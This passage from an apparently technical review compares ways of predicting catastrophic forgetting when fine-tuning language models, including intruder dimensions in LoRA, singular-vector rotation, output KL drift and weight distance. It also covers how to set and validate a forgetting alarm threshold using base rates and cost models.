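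The rule was more useful for identifying which layers of a finished adapter contained intruders. Its average AUC was 0.89 over the 14 adapters that had some layers with intruders and some without. The AUC is the probability that the rule gives a randomly chosen layer with an intruder a higher risk than a randomly chosen layer without one, so guessing would score 0.5. It does not measure how well the rule predicts forgetting.

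Most real intruders appeared at a slightly lower strength than predicted, typically by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5. Trained updates don't point in random directions, and they have several strong components, any of which may cross the threshold first. Correcting for these two properties removed most of the error. Using the largest old singular value in place of θ̄ gave predictions within a factor of two for only 71% of layers, but it ranked the layers of each adapter slightly better than the main version of the rule (rank correlation 0.72 against 0.66).

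### From intruders to lost performance

To connect the thresholds with forgetting, Xie and Alanwar scaled whole adapters up and down and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. They defined the start of forgetting as the first strength at which perplexity exceeded 1.5 times the base model's. Across 16 adapters, the rank correlation between this strength and the median measured threshold was 0.86. Forgetting typically began at 1.4 times the median threshold.

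For example, an adapter that trained Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics had a median threshold of 1.74. Its perplexity was 7.2 at the trained strength, 13.7 at double strength and 15,562 at four times. An instruction-following adapter for Qwen2.5-7B had a median threshold of 3.80, and its perplexity rose only from 6.7 to 7.8 over the same range.

The correlation of 0.86 probably overstates how much counting intruders adds to measuring the size of the update. Both quantities are multiples of the trained update, so an adapter with a larger update tends to have lower values of both. In a second batch of experiments, their ratio ranged from 0.28 to 2.97, so in some models perplexity had risen sharply well before half of the layers had an intruder.

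A better test holds the size of the update constant. Xie and Alanwar applied an adapter only to the layers that the rule placed above their thresholds, then only to those below, and matched the total L2 norm of the two updates. With a Mistral-7B adapter at twice its trained strength, updating the layers above their thresholds raised perplexity from 4.9 to 9,340, while updating the layers below raised it to 39. A plain weight distance would not reveal this difference because both updates have the same norm.

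The other two models showed much smaller differences. On Qwen, at four times the trained strength, perplexity rose by 4.20 with the layers above the threshold and by 2.69 with those below, a ratio of about 1.6. On Llama the ratio was about 1.5. Matching the norms pushed some of the supposedly safe layers past their own thresholds, so these figures may understate the effect. But the two sets of layers could also differ in sensitivity for reasons unrelated to intruders.

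Xie and Alanwar also used the thresholds to limit the strength of the update to each Mistral layer during training. This reduced the rise in perplexity from 4.71 to 1.77 and slightly improved performance on the new task. Reducing all the updates uniformly to the same average strength worked about as well. Halving the learning rate worked better, limiting the rise to 1.12 and cutting the share of layers with intruders from 91% to 27%. Within one training recipe, a simple measure of update strength may therefore be enough to rank runs by risk. The thresholds are more helpful for judging how strong an update is safe for a particular base model. With the same recipe at rank 256, 91% of Mistral's layers had intruders, but none of OLMo-2's did.

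### Forgetting without intruders

Full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights directly, produces almost no intruders. When Xie and Alanwar fully fine-tuned models, the updates spread over roughly 385 directions per matrix in Qwen and 345 in Llama. The strongest component outside the main old directions was typically less than 1% of the threshold, and at most 0.5% of the layers had an intruder.

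These models can still forget. In the single-task experiments by Shuttleworth and colleagues, full fine-tuning generally caused more forgetting than LoRA, even when both did equally well on the new task. Ranking the two methods by intruder count would therefore have put them in the wrong order. Over the sequence of six tasks, however, the fully fine-tuned model, which did not accumulate intruders, forgot the least.

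Shuttleworth and colleagues suggest choosing the model with fewer intruders when two perform equally well on the new task. This is reasonable for two LoRA models with the same base. But a count of zero is not evidence that a model has kept its old abilities if it was fully fine-tuned or trained with LoRA at a very high rank. A LLaMA2-7B model fine-tuned on mathematics with LoRA at rank 2,048 had no intruders among its leading directions.

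### Rotation of the old directions

Full fine-tuning may rotate the old singular vectors without introducing new ones, so several researchers have measured that rotation. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, fine-tuned all the weights of a Llama and a Qwen model on a card game in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in a harder test. Llama's accuracy on the harder test peaked at checkpoint 140 and then declined, while its accuracy under the original rule kept improving.

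They then took the last checkpoint, number 1,100, and restored parts of its matrices to their state at the peak. Restoring the singular values made almost no difference. Restoring the singular vectors of the first ten and last five layers brought back some of Llama's lost accuracy, but similar changes had little effect on Qwen.

Jin and colleagues conclude that rotation of the singular vectors matters more than changes in the singular values. Their experiment is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the singular values had changed by at most about 0.005. Putting back the old singular vectors therefore restores nearly all of the old matrix, which would have undone most of the damage whatever its cause.

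Rotation can also be misleading, because singular vectors with nearly equal singular values can rotate into each other with little effect on what the matrix does. Suppose a 2 by 2 diagonal matrix has singular values of 1.00 and 0.99, and an update adds 0.01 to both off-diagonal entries. The update turns the singular vectors by 32 degrees. If the singular values were 1.00 and 0.50, the same update would turn them by about 1 degree.

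A classical theorem limits how far the leading directions can rotate if the update is small compared with the gap between neighbouring singular values. These gaps are often very small in language models. Xie and Alanwar found that in all 9,840 of their scans, the trained updates were too large for the theorem to apply.

It is therefore better to compare whole groups of directions, using principal angles. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one group's span and any direction in the other's. Each later angle is found the same way, using only directions perpendicular to those already chosen from the same span. If two singular vectors only rotate into each other, the space they span stays the same, so all the angles are zero.

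*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests whether limiting such changes preserves old abilities. The method adds a penalty to the training loss,

‖UᵀΔWV‖²,

where U and V hold the 768 leading output and input directions of the original matrix. The penalty counts only the part of the update that acts between those directions. After training on mathematics, the average scores on six tests of other abilities were:

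| | Original model | Standard fine-tuning | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.6 | 43.3 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.1 | 52.7 | 53.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 47.3 | 41.1 | 42.8 |

The penalty prevented about half of the average loss in the larger Qwen model and a quarter in the smaller one, and both models did better at mathematics than with standard fine-tuning. The penalty also reduced the rotation of the leading directions. Calculating the penalized quantity for a finished model requires no old data, but the penalty's success in preventing forgetting doesn't show that this quantity would detect it.

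There is some reason to expect it to be informative. In the first attention layer, the interactions among the leading directions made up about 5% of the matrix but accounted for about 20% of the squared gradients, which estimate Fisher information. These directions are more sensitive than average, but most of the sensitivity is elsewhere.

### Overlap between old and new tasks

Principal angles can also compare the directions that matter for an old task with those that a new task will change. This requires data from both tasks, but it can give a warning before training starts. Steele (2026), in *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, proposed a simple law for LoRA:

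forgetting = a(1 − cos²φ) + b,

where φ is the smallest principal angle between the two tasks' gradients, and a and b are constants fitted to the data.

The fitted a is positive, so the law predicts more forgetting when the tasks have less in common. One would expect the opposite, because a step at right angles to the old task's gradient leaves the old loss unchanged to a first approximation. Steele's derivation contains a term that shrinks as the angle grows, and the final formula doesn't follow from it. Steele acknowledges that the direction of the relationship comes from the experiments.

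Those experiments gave inconsistent results. The correlation between angle and forgetting was 0.994 on artificial tasks that Steele constructed to have chosen angles, but −0.507 on pairs of tasks from split CIFAR-100. An analysis by layer gave +0.525. Steele explains the negative result by saying that transfer is easier between similar tasks, so they cause less forgetting, but that would produce a positive correlation. The real-data correlations are also very uncertain because they come from only eight to ten pairs of tasks. Steele estimates that a correlation of 0.5 from eight pairs is compatible with anything from −0.2 to 0.9.

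Forgetting may not consistently rise or fall with the angle. In the linear model that Goldfarb and colleagues analysed, tasks of intermediate similarity caused the most forgetting when the model had many spare parameters. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) offers an explanation in terms of features, the properties of the input that a network represents internally. Tasks interfere most when they share features but need them arranged differently, and barely interfere when their features are entirely separate. Forgetting could therefore rise with the angle in a sample of mostly similar tasks and fall with it in a sample of mostly different ones.

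Measuring how strongly the two tasks interact may work better than measuring an angle alone. *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank* (2026) calculates a matrix describing the coupling between a network's outputs on the old task and its training on the new one. On split MNIST, the size of this matrix had a rank correlation of 0.88 with later forgetting, over ten pairs of tasks and three repeats. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was only 0.36 and could have been due to chance.

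The vulnerable directions also move as training continues. After four more tasks on split MNIST, the space they spanned had turned by an average of 26 degrees from its original position, and some directions had turned by up to 83 degrees. On CIFAR-10 the average was 34 degrees. Saved directions therefore go out of date, as saved Fisher values do.

Monitoring a handful of directions may not be enough for language models. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) kept the weights of Pythia-410M, a small language model, fixed and trained only an added low-rank output layer on text from four domains. At every layer, at least 285 of the 1,024 dimensions were needed to account for 80% of the interference, and protecting only the few strongest dimensions did not prevent forgetting.

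Comparing the model's internal representations of old and new facts gives a more encouraging result. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) taught a model 10,000 new facts about invented subjects under four naming conditions. Plausible place names have representations close to those of real places, so learning them disturbs what the model knows about places such as Milan. The representations of random character strings overlap much less with those of real names, and learning them causes less forgetting. Ranking the four conditions by overlap in the original model gave the same order as ranking them by how much the model later forgot. Four conditions are too few to set a threshold, and the measure requires running the model on both sets of facts, but it can be computed before any weights change.

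## Comparing weight distance with other predictors of forgetting

Instead of using weight distance, one can try to predict forgetting by measuring how far a model's outputs or internal activations have moved, or by looking up the learning rate and the number of training steps. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues made the most direct comparison by calculating several of these measures for the same fine-tuned networks. The change in output probabilities predicted forgetting far better than any weight distance they tested.

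### Two ways to teach one task

Shenfeld and colleagues compared these predictors after finding that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning (RL). SFT trains a model to reproduce supplied answers, while RL has the model generate its own answers and makes the rewarded ones more likely. The researchers used both methods to teach Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, with dozens of settings for each method. At similar accuracy on the new task, the RL models kept nearly all of their old abilities, while the SFT models lost much more, especially after training on mathematics.

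Finding out why required far more runs than are practical with a language model, so the researchers built a small substitute called ParityMNIST. The network sees a handwritten digit and must name any digit of the same parity. For a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. Many different sets of output probabilities therefore give perfect accuracy, much as a language model can answer a question with many different replies.

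The researchers first trained a three-layer network on 500 ParityMNIST images and 500 images from FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes, with an extra input marking each image's task. They then fine-tuned it on ParityMNIST alone and measured how much it forgot about FashionMNIST. In the RL runs, any answer with the right parity earned the reward. One SFT version labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, and another randomly chose either 0 or 4 for even digits and either 1 or 5 for odd ones.

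Suppose the original network, shown a 4, gives each of the five even digits a probability of 0.2. RL can leave these probabilities unchanged, because all five answers earn the reward. SFT with the label 0 might raise the probability of 0 to 0.96 and leave 0.01 for each of the others. Both networks would get the parity right, but the SFT network would have a KL divergence of about 2.1 from the original.

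The researchers also worked out which labels would give perfect accuracy on the task with the least KL divergence. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than RL. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network did about as well as RL, so RL's advantage seems to come from the answers the network learns and not from the algorithm. These interventions are better evidence than a correlation, but they don't rule out a role for weight distance, because labels close to the network's old answers probably also make the weights move less.

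### The table of predictors

For each measure, Shenfeld and colleagues pooled the results from all the training methods and fitted a quadratic curve that predicts forgetting from that measure. Forward KL is measured from the original model to the fine-tuned one, and reverse KL in the other direction. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. The spectral norm of a weight change is its largest singular value.

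| What changed | Measure | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs on the new task | Forward KL | 0.96 |
| | Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| | Total variation | 0.80 |
| | L2 distance | 0.56 |
| Weights | Fisher-weighted L2 | 0.58 |
| | Spectral norm | 0.58 |
| | L1 distance | 0.34 |
| Activations | L2 distance | 0.55 |
| | L1 distance | 0.52 |

The Fisher-weighted distance predicted forgetting surprisingly poorly. Its weights came from old-task inputs, which forward KL did not use, and for small parameter changes it should approximate the output drift on those inputs. Some runs used high learning rates, which may have moved the parameters too far for the approximation to hold.

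All of these figures come from the small ParityMNIST network. In the language models, forward KL reached an R² of 0.71, but the paper gives no comparable figures for weight distance, so the results don't establish whether KL is a better predictor than weight distance in language models, or by how much.

The effective sample is also smaller than the number of data points. Each method contributed about 500 points but only 60 complete runs, one for each combination of 15 learning rates, two schedules and two training lengths. The other points are checkpoints saved during training, and neighbouring checkpoints have much in common.

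Fitting one curve to all the methods is a demanding test, because a measure can predict forgetting well within each method and still score poorly if the curve differs between methods. Activation change had this problem, with separate curves for different training objectives. Weight distance may have had it too, in which case it could still be useful to someone who always trains the same way.

Neither the sparsity nor the rank of the weight update predicted forgetting. Earlier work had suggested that RL forgets less because it changes only a small share of the weights. Shenfeld and colleagues traced this sparsity to bf16 rounding. When they trained in 32-bit arithmetic, the sparsity disappeared and performance was the same. Rank could not distinguish the methods because they all produced full-rank updates.

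### Why output drift might work better

Output drift is unaffected by weight changes that don't alter the model's behaviour. When the weights in the earlier example change from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1), the two changes cancel and the KL divergence is zero. KL divergence also reflects interactions between parameters that a diagonal Fisher estimate leaves out, and it remains exact when the weights change a lot.

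This explains why drift on the old task's inputs should predict forgetting, but Shenfeld and colleagues measured drift on the new task's inputs. For a small displacement Δ, the two quantities are

new-task KL ≈ ½ ΔᵀF_new Δ and forgetting ≈ ½ ΔᵀH_old Δ,

where F_new is the Fisher matrix for the new inputs and H_old is the Hessian of the old loss. They rise together if the displacement mostly follows directions that matter to both tasks.

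Suppose a model has two parameters, which training changes by x and y. The new-task KL is 50x² + 50y², and the old loss rises by 50x². Changing only the first parameter by 0.1 gives a KL of 0.5 and raises the old loss by 0.5. Changing only the second by 0.1 gives the same KL but causes no forgetting. Over many runs, KL will predict forgetting well if the runs change the two parameters in similar proportions, and badly if some runs mostly change the first and others mostly change the second.

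In the small network, Shenfeld and colleagues compared each training step with the direction that would most increase the loss on the old task, pictures of clothes. Steps that caused more KL drift on the new task, digits, tended to point more in that direction. They say they don't know why drift on a new task should disrupt old knowledge.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) studies a simple model whose output is a mixture, with weight β on old behaviour and 1 − β on new behaviour. SFT on new data alone has its lowest loss at β = 0, so it removes the old behaviour entirely. Drift and forgetting always occur together in this model because the probabilities must add up to 1. But a language model has a separate set of probabilities for every prompt, so its answers about mathematics can change without its answers about French changing.

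### From drift to lost performance

There is a mathematical limit on how much performance a given amount of output drift can cost. Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TMS*, prove that for any test scored between 0 and 1,

|new score − old score| ≤ average of √(2 KL(new ‖ old)),

where the average runs over the test's prompts and KL compares the two models' probabilities for whole answers.

The proof first limits the change in expected score using total variation, the amount of probability that moves from some answers to others. It then applies Pinsker's inequality, which bounds total variation by √(KL/2). Khan and colleagues allow the expected score to change by twice the total variation, but the factor of two is unnecessary for scores between 0 and 1, so the limit can be √(KL/2). *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound with this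 tighter constant, using KL in the other direction.

With the tighter version, a KL of 0.02 on every prompt means that accuracy can fall by at most 10 percentage points. At a KL of 2, the limit is 100 points. A 500-token answer reaches that KL with an average drift of only 0.004 per token, so the bound is seldom informative for long answers. The actual drop in accuracy can also be much smaller than the bound allows, because a model that rephrases all its answers may drift a long way and still get every question right.

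More importantly, the bound applies to drift on prompts that test the old ability. The finding in *RL's Razor* is practical because it uses drift on new-task prompts instead, and the bound doesn't support that. For example, if the new task is mathematics and the old ability is French, a model could answer mathematics questions exactly as before, with zero KL on those prompts, and still reply to every French question with nonsense.

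Luo and colleagues argue that new-task KL can stand in for old-task KL only when the two tasks have similar inputs. They used RL to train vision-language models on five tasks in a row, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts, and the models forgot a great deal. Penalizing KL on the current task did not prevent the forgetting and made the new tasks harder to learn.

*Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) found a similar contrast for internal representations. Drift on each old task's own inputs tracked how much of that task the model forgot, but a broader measure of drift did not. In Llama-3-8B, broad drift was 6.1% for a method that stored new learning in an added lookup table and 30.3% for one that merged each update into the model. Yet the loss on old tasks rose more with the lookup table (0.69) than with merging (0.46).

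### Replications in language models

In most later experiments, methods that produced much more output drift also produced more forgetting. Results are much less consistent on whether drift can rank similarly trained models by how much they forget.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained two small language models on three tasks using RL, SFT on a larger model's answers, and SFT on the model's own correct answers. Across the 18 combinations of model, task and method, the correlation between forward KL and the average loss on other tasks was 0.52. RL had the lowest KL and the least forgetting for every model and task. But between the two kinds of SFT, the model with the higher KL forgot more in only two of six comparisons, which is no better than guessing.

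Their results also show that KL is a poor guide to forgetting when comparing models trained on different tasks. Qwen2.5-1.5B had a KL of only 3.0 after SFT on its own answers to general-knowledge questions, but its accuracy on other tasks fell by 14 percentage points. Llama-3.2-1B had a KL of 70.6 after RL on an arithmetic game, but its accuracy on other tasks rose slightly. Khan and colleagues likewise found that forgetting increased with KL on new-task prompts. However, the SFT methods in their experiments clustered at the high end and RL at the low end, so most of the trend may come from the difference between the two groups.

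In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) report the results that disagree most with *RL's Razor*. They taught models new facts from either KUP, a set of invented news stories, or BioASQ, a set of biomedical documents. They then compared the KL on the training data with losses on IFEval, which tests instruction-following, and MATH, a set of competition problems.

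| Model | New data | Correlation with IFEval loss | Correlation with MATH loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | KUP | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | BioASQ | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | KUP | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | BioASQ | −0.55 | −0.40 |

All four correlations are positive for the news stories, but three of the four are negative for the biomedical documents. Each is calculated from only six models, as Padmanabhan and colleagues acknowledge. With six points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 in size to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and all of these are well below that. A measured value of 0.5 is compatible with a true value from about −0.5 to 0.9. The table is therefore a good reason to doubt that KL predicts forgetting everywhere as well as it did on ParityMNIST, but it doesn't show that KL fails to predict forgetting.

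The same paper contains a predictor that uses neither weights nor outputs on the new task, which is how much each ability had improved during the developer's training after pretraining. Models tended to lose the abilities that had improved most, such as instruction-following, mathematics and coding. Across seven tests, the correlation between the earlier gain and the later loss was between 0.83 and 0.98 for three models and 0.56 for a fourth. The gain and the loss are both calculated from the score just before fine-tuning, so noise in that score inflates the correlation somewhat. This predictor suggests which abilities to check, whereas KL and weight distance are meant to identify which models are likely to have forgotten more.

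In one comparison, weight distance predicted forgetting better than KL did. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared RL with evolution strategies, which try randomly altered copies of a model and move the weights towards the more successful ones. After 500 steps on an arithmetic game, evolution strategies had moved the weights about 1,000 times as far as RL had. The evolution strategies model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, had dropped by about 10% from its best value, while the RL model's accuracy stayed stable. KL rose as accuracy fell under evolution strategies, but under RL it varied without a matching loss of accuracy.

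Abdi and colleagues conclude that KL is a less reliable indicator of forgetting than weight distance across the two methods. A single old-task test is weak evidence for this. The RL model barely forgot, so there was little forgetting for any measure to predict within its run, and its training included a penalty on KL. One of the methods adds random noise to every weight, and the gap in weight distance was so large that almost any measure of the size of the change would have separated the two. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about more ordinary differences in distance.

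The measures can agree when only one setting varies. *Learning New Facts with QLoRA* (2026) used LoRA on a model with compressed weights and varied the rank. At higher ranks, the model forgot more, and both KL and the size of the weight update were larger. The highest rank also had the most intruder dimensions. Someone using only this recipe could choose whichever measure was easiest to compute.

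*CRAFT* (2026) reports the opposite of the usual relationship, with a rank correlation of −0.65 between KL and forgetting over 11 tasks. The correlation is negative because the method measures KL before merging each update into the model, then gives updates with high KL less weight in the merge. Drift has to be measured on the model that people will use, which here is the merged one.

Weight distance can be a poor guide to which model has forgotten least, among models that perform similarly on the new task. *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026) studied CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Among runs within two percentage points of the best accuracy on a set of texture photographs, choosing by weight change picked one with 23.0% retention when another had 86.2%. CKA, which compares two models by whether they treat the same pairs of inputs as similar, was a better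 guide and required a few hundred unlabelled images from the new task.

This may only seem to contradict the mediocre results for activation change in *RL's Razor*, because CKA measures something different. Rotating all of a model's activations together changes their L2 distance from the originals without changing which inputs have similar activations. When Shenfeld and colleagues used a variant of CKA on Wikipedia paragraphs, similarity to the original model was 0.94 after RL and 0.56 after SFT. They did not report how well this similarity predicted forgetting across runs.

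### What weight distance has in its favour

Weight distance requires no inputs, so nobody has to decide which abilities to examine, and two people who subtract the same checkpoints will get the same result. A KL value depends on the prompts, the direction of the divergence, and whether the drift is summed over an answer or averaged per token. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, KL ranged from 0.4 to about 1,255, with each value estimated from 100 examples.

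It also covers the whole model, whereas a KL of zero on some set of prompts leaves open what happened on all the others.

Weight distance has a smaller computational advantage over KL with LoRA. Measuring KL normally requires keeping two complete models in memory, but Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* that a LoRA model contains the original, so one copy of the main weights is enough for both. If suitable prompts are also available, there is little reason to rely on weight distance alone.

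### A fair test

None of these experiments compares weight distance and output drift across many language models with varied training. A fair test would vary the training method, the learning rate and the new task independently, with several random repeats of each combination. It would then measure each trained model's old abilities, weight distances and output drift. *Privileged Context as Drift in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a workable procedure that measures the change in accuracy on five benchmarks, the KL on the fine-tuned model's own answers and the L2 norm of the update. Where old-task prompts exist, the test should also measure KL on those to show how much the choice of prompts matters.

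The models should also be about equally good at the new task, so that differences in learning aren't mistaken for differences in forgetting. In *PRISM* (2026), for example, freezing some layers reduced forgetting only because the model learned less of the new task.

Correlations within a training recipe and across recipes need separate reports. The following invented results show how different they can be:

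| | Weight distance of three models | Forgetting (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe A | 1, 2, 3 | 5, 4, 3 |
| Recipe B | 7, 8, 9 | 25, 24, 23 |

The correlation over all six models is 0.94, but within each recipe it is −1. Someone using weight distance would correctly identify recipe B as the riskier one, but would always choose the worse of two models made with the same recipe. A measure can also work well within each recipe but poorly across recipes, if the recipes follow different curves.

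Weight distance should predict forgetting better than learning rate and number of training steps, which anyone who runs the training already knows. Padmanabhan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the news stories at two learning rates. The model's IFEval score fell from 85.3 to 68.1 at the rate that was best for learning the new facts, but only to 82.0 at a rate chosen to limit forgetting. Accuracy on the new facts was nearly as high at the second rate, at 33.9% compared with 35.1%. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) reran SFT experiments from a paper by Shenfeld and co-authors on training a model to match a teacher's output probabilities. Changing only the learning rate and batch size preserved more of the old abilities, with similar gains on the new task. The 2026 paper also reports difficulty reproducing as much forgetting as Shenfeld and co-authors had found.

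This doesn't refute the link between KL and forgetting, since the gentler settings may also have produced less drift. But a high learning rate can increase weight distance, output drift and forgetting at once. A test should therefore check whether a measure still predicts forgetting among models trained with the same learning rate and number of steps, and whether it improves predictions for a training recipe not used to fit the curve.

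Such a test requires one final checkpoint from each of many separate runs. Even with 30 runs, a measured correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value between about 0.2 and 0.7. Thirty runs are therefore enough to tell a useful measure from a useless one, but not to choose between two measures with similar results.

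## Setting a warning threshold and testing it on new runs

To use a weight distance or any other score as an alarm, someone has to choose a threshold above which they will act. Setting that threshold requires a definition of unacceptable forgetting, past runs with known outcomes, and separate runs to test whether the alarm works.

### Deciding how much forgetting is too much

*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* counts an average loss of more than 2 percentage points across nine old abilities as mild forgetting and one of more than 12 points as catastrophic. But a model that loses 18 points on one of the nine tests and nothing on the others has an average loss of only 2 points. In the paper's experiments, most of the loss was in tests where the model writes out an answer, such as coding, while multiple-choice scores were fairly stable. Setting a limit for each important ability as well as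 for the average is therefore safer.

The limit should also be larger than the noise in the test. With 500 questions and an accuracy of about 70%, the standard error of one measurement is about 2 points, so an unharmed model could easily count as damaged under a 2-point limit.

### Choosing and testing the threshold

The next step is to fine-tune many models, record each one's score and test its old abilities. One can then count how many bad runs each possible threshold would have caught and how many harmless runs it would have flagged. The threshold that looks best on these runs does so partly by luck, so its error rates have to be measured on runs that weren't used to choose it.

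Neighbouring checkpoints are very similar, so all checkpoints from one run should stay on the same side of the split. Testing on runs with new random seeds shows whether the alarm works when only chance differs. To learn whether it also works when the training setup changes, it can be tested on runs with new tasks or a new optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes). These results are worth reporting separately, because an alarm that fails with a new optimiser may still be useful to someone who keeps using the original one.

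### A worked example

Suppose that 20 of 200 runs forget badly. An alarm catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 15% of the rest.

| | Forgot badly | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 16 | 27 | 43 |
| No alarm | 4 | 153 | 157 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The alarm sounds on 43 runs, of which 16 (37%) show bad forgetting, and it misses 4 other bad runs. It is still informative, because the chance of bad forgetting is 10% across all runs, 37% after an alarm and 2.5% without one. With only 20 bad runs, catching 16 is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from about 58% to 92%.

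If only 1% of runs forgot badly, the same alarm would be right about 5% of the time. For half of its alarms to be right, it could wrongly flag only about 0.8% of harmless runs. When an event is rare, the false alarm rate limits how useful a detector can be. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes this point about software that detects break-ins to computer systems.

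Researchers who validate a detector often include runs with very high learning rates so that some models forget badly. Bad runs then make up a larger share of the test sample than they would in ordinary use, so a larger share of the detector's alarms will be correct.

### What a miss costs

*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) uses a cost model from 1922 in which acting costs C and failing to act when necessary costs L. The best threshold is C/L if the score is a calibrated probability, meaning that about 10% of runs with a score of 10% turn out to have bad forgetting. If missing a bad run costs 50 times as much as a retention test, the threshold is 2%, and it is worth testing every run with a higher score.

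Fitting a curve to the share of past runs that forgot badly at each weight distance gives an estimate of the probability that a new run at a given distance has forgotten badly. The estimate becomes unreliable if that share later changes, and Flores and colleagues assume in their analysis that it doesn't.

For the 200 runs in the example, the costs are:

| Policy | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Test no runs | 20L |
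| Test the runs the alarm flags | 43C + 4L |
| Test every run | 200C |

Testing only the flagged runs is cheapest when a miss costs between about 2.7 and 39 times as much as a test. If a miss costs less than that, even the flagged runs aren't worth testing. Testing every run is cheapest above that range, because the four missed runs would cost more than testing the 157 unflagged ones. These figures assume that a retention test always reveals bad forgetting. An hour of automatic testing costs little compared with releasing a damaged model to many users, so it makes sense to test every run before such a release. The alarm is more useful when tests are slow or there are thousands of checkpoints.

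### Why a threshold does not carry over

As the experiments by Watts and colleagues suggested, the safe distance differs between base models and shrinks as pretraining continues. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* when they pretrained small language models on 4 to 128 billion tokens and added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer the pretraining, the more the noise raised perplexity on pretraining text. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also did more damage after longer pretraining.

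The optimiser matters too. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (Qu, Huang and Horvath, 2026) compares Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, with the newer Muon. Qu and co-authors fine-tuned Llama 2-7B on mathematics and measured forgetting on five common-sense tests. The distances in the table are relative to Adam's for the same type of fine-tuning.

| | L2 distance | Average common-sense score |
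|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 63.5 |
| Full fine-tuning, Adam | 1.00 | 56.8 |
| Full fine-tuning, Muon | 2.37 | 55.4 |
| LoRA, Adam | 1.00 | 57.7 |
| LoRA, Muon | 0.83 | 56.9 |

With full fine-tuning, Muon moved the weights more than twice as far as Adam but lost only 1.4 points more. A threshold set just above Adam's distance would flag the Muon run for a small difference in forgetting. With LoRA, Muon moved the weights less than Adam but lost 0.8 points more, though with only three repeats this gap may be due to chance.

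The optimiser used in pretraining also affects forgetting. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, pretrained one small GPT-2 model with Adam and another with Muon, then fine-tuned each with both optimisers. Using the same optimiser in both stages always gave the best trade-off between learning and forgetting. They also compared LoRA with full fine-tuning over a range of learning rates. For every LoRA checkpoint, they found a fully fine-tuned one that had forgotten less and learned at least as much.

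LoRA usually moves the weights less than full fine-tuning does, but it isn't always safer. In the reinforcement learning experiments in *What Broke & Why* (2026), LoRA moved the weights about a seventh as far and left the embedding and output layers unchanged. A threshold chosen from fully fine-tuned models could therefore easily miss a damaging LoRA update.

Even with one base model, plain distance may not provide a usable threshold. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* tracked the L1 and L2 norms and the largest change in any single parameter, both in absolute terms and relative to the original weights. None of these differed noticeably between the settings that caused catastrophic forgetting and those that did not. The paper gives no figures for this comparison, so there may have been a weak signal, but the result is direct evidence against relying on plain distance as a warning.

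### Predicting forgetting before a run

Su and Zhang's *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?* (2026) is the strictest test so far of whether measurements at the start of fine-tuning can be used to predict forgetting. Their method measures how each protected fact responds to small parameter changes, so unlike a weight distance, it requires access to those facts.

In the main experiments, a model learned 320 invented facts, 64 of which were chosen for protection, and was then trained on 128 new facts with LoRA. The margin for each protected fact was the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the most likely wrong answer. Margins were checked every ten steps in runs of 40 steps, and a fact counted as forgotten if its margin fell below zero at any check.

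To build a local model of the training, the researchers completed one reference run, then returned to various points in it. At each point, they pushed the parameters slightly along each of eight directions and replayed the rest of the run with the same data. For each fact, the changes in its margin gave a list of response coefficients q. If a new push combines those directions with weights u, the predicted change in the margin is q · u. In 15 validation runs on six models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.974 to 0.998.

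Five forecasts built on this accurate local model nevertheless failed. Su and Zhang had fixed a criterion for each one in advance and tested it on new data:

| Forecast | Result |
|---|---|
| The probability of forgetting each fact, with an average error of at most 0.05 | The error was 0.060, all from false alarms |
| Rotating the noise added during training changes the forgetting rate by 0.145 | It changed by 0.032, with an interval that excluded 0.145 |
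| A measure of drift in the coefficients ranks facts by prediction error | The rank correlation fell from 0.639 to 0.075 on new facts |
| Two runs with the same margins have the same range of possible futures | The futures differed (p = 0.00035) |
| A two-dimensional summary predicts how runs diverge | It predicted the size of the divergence but not its direction |

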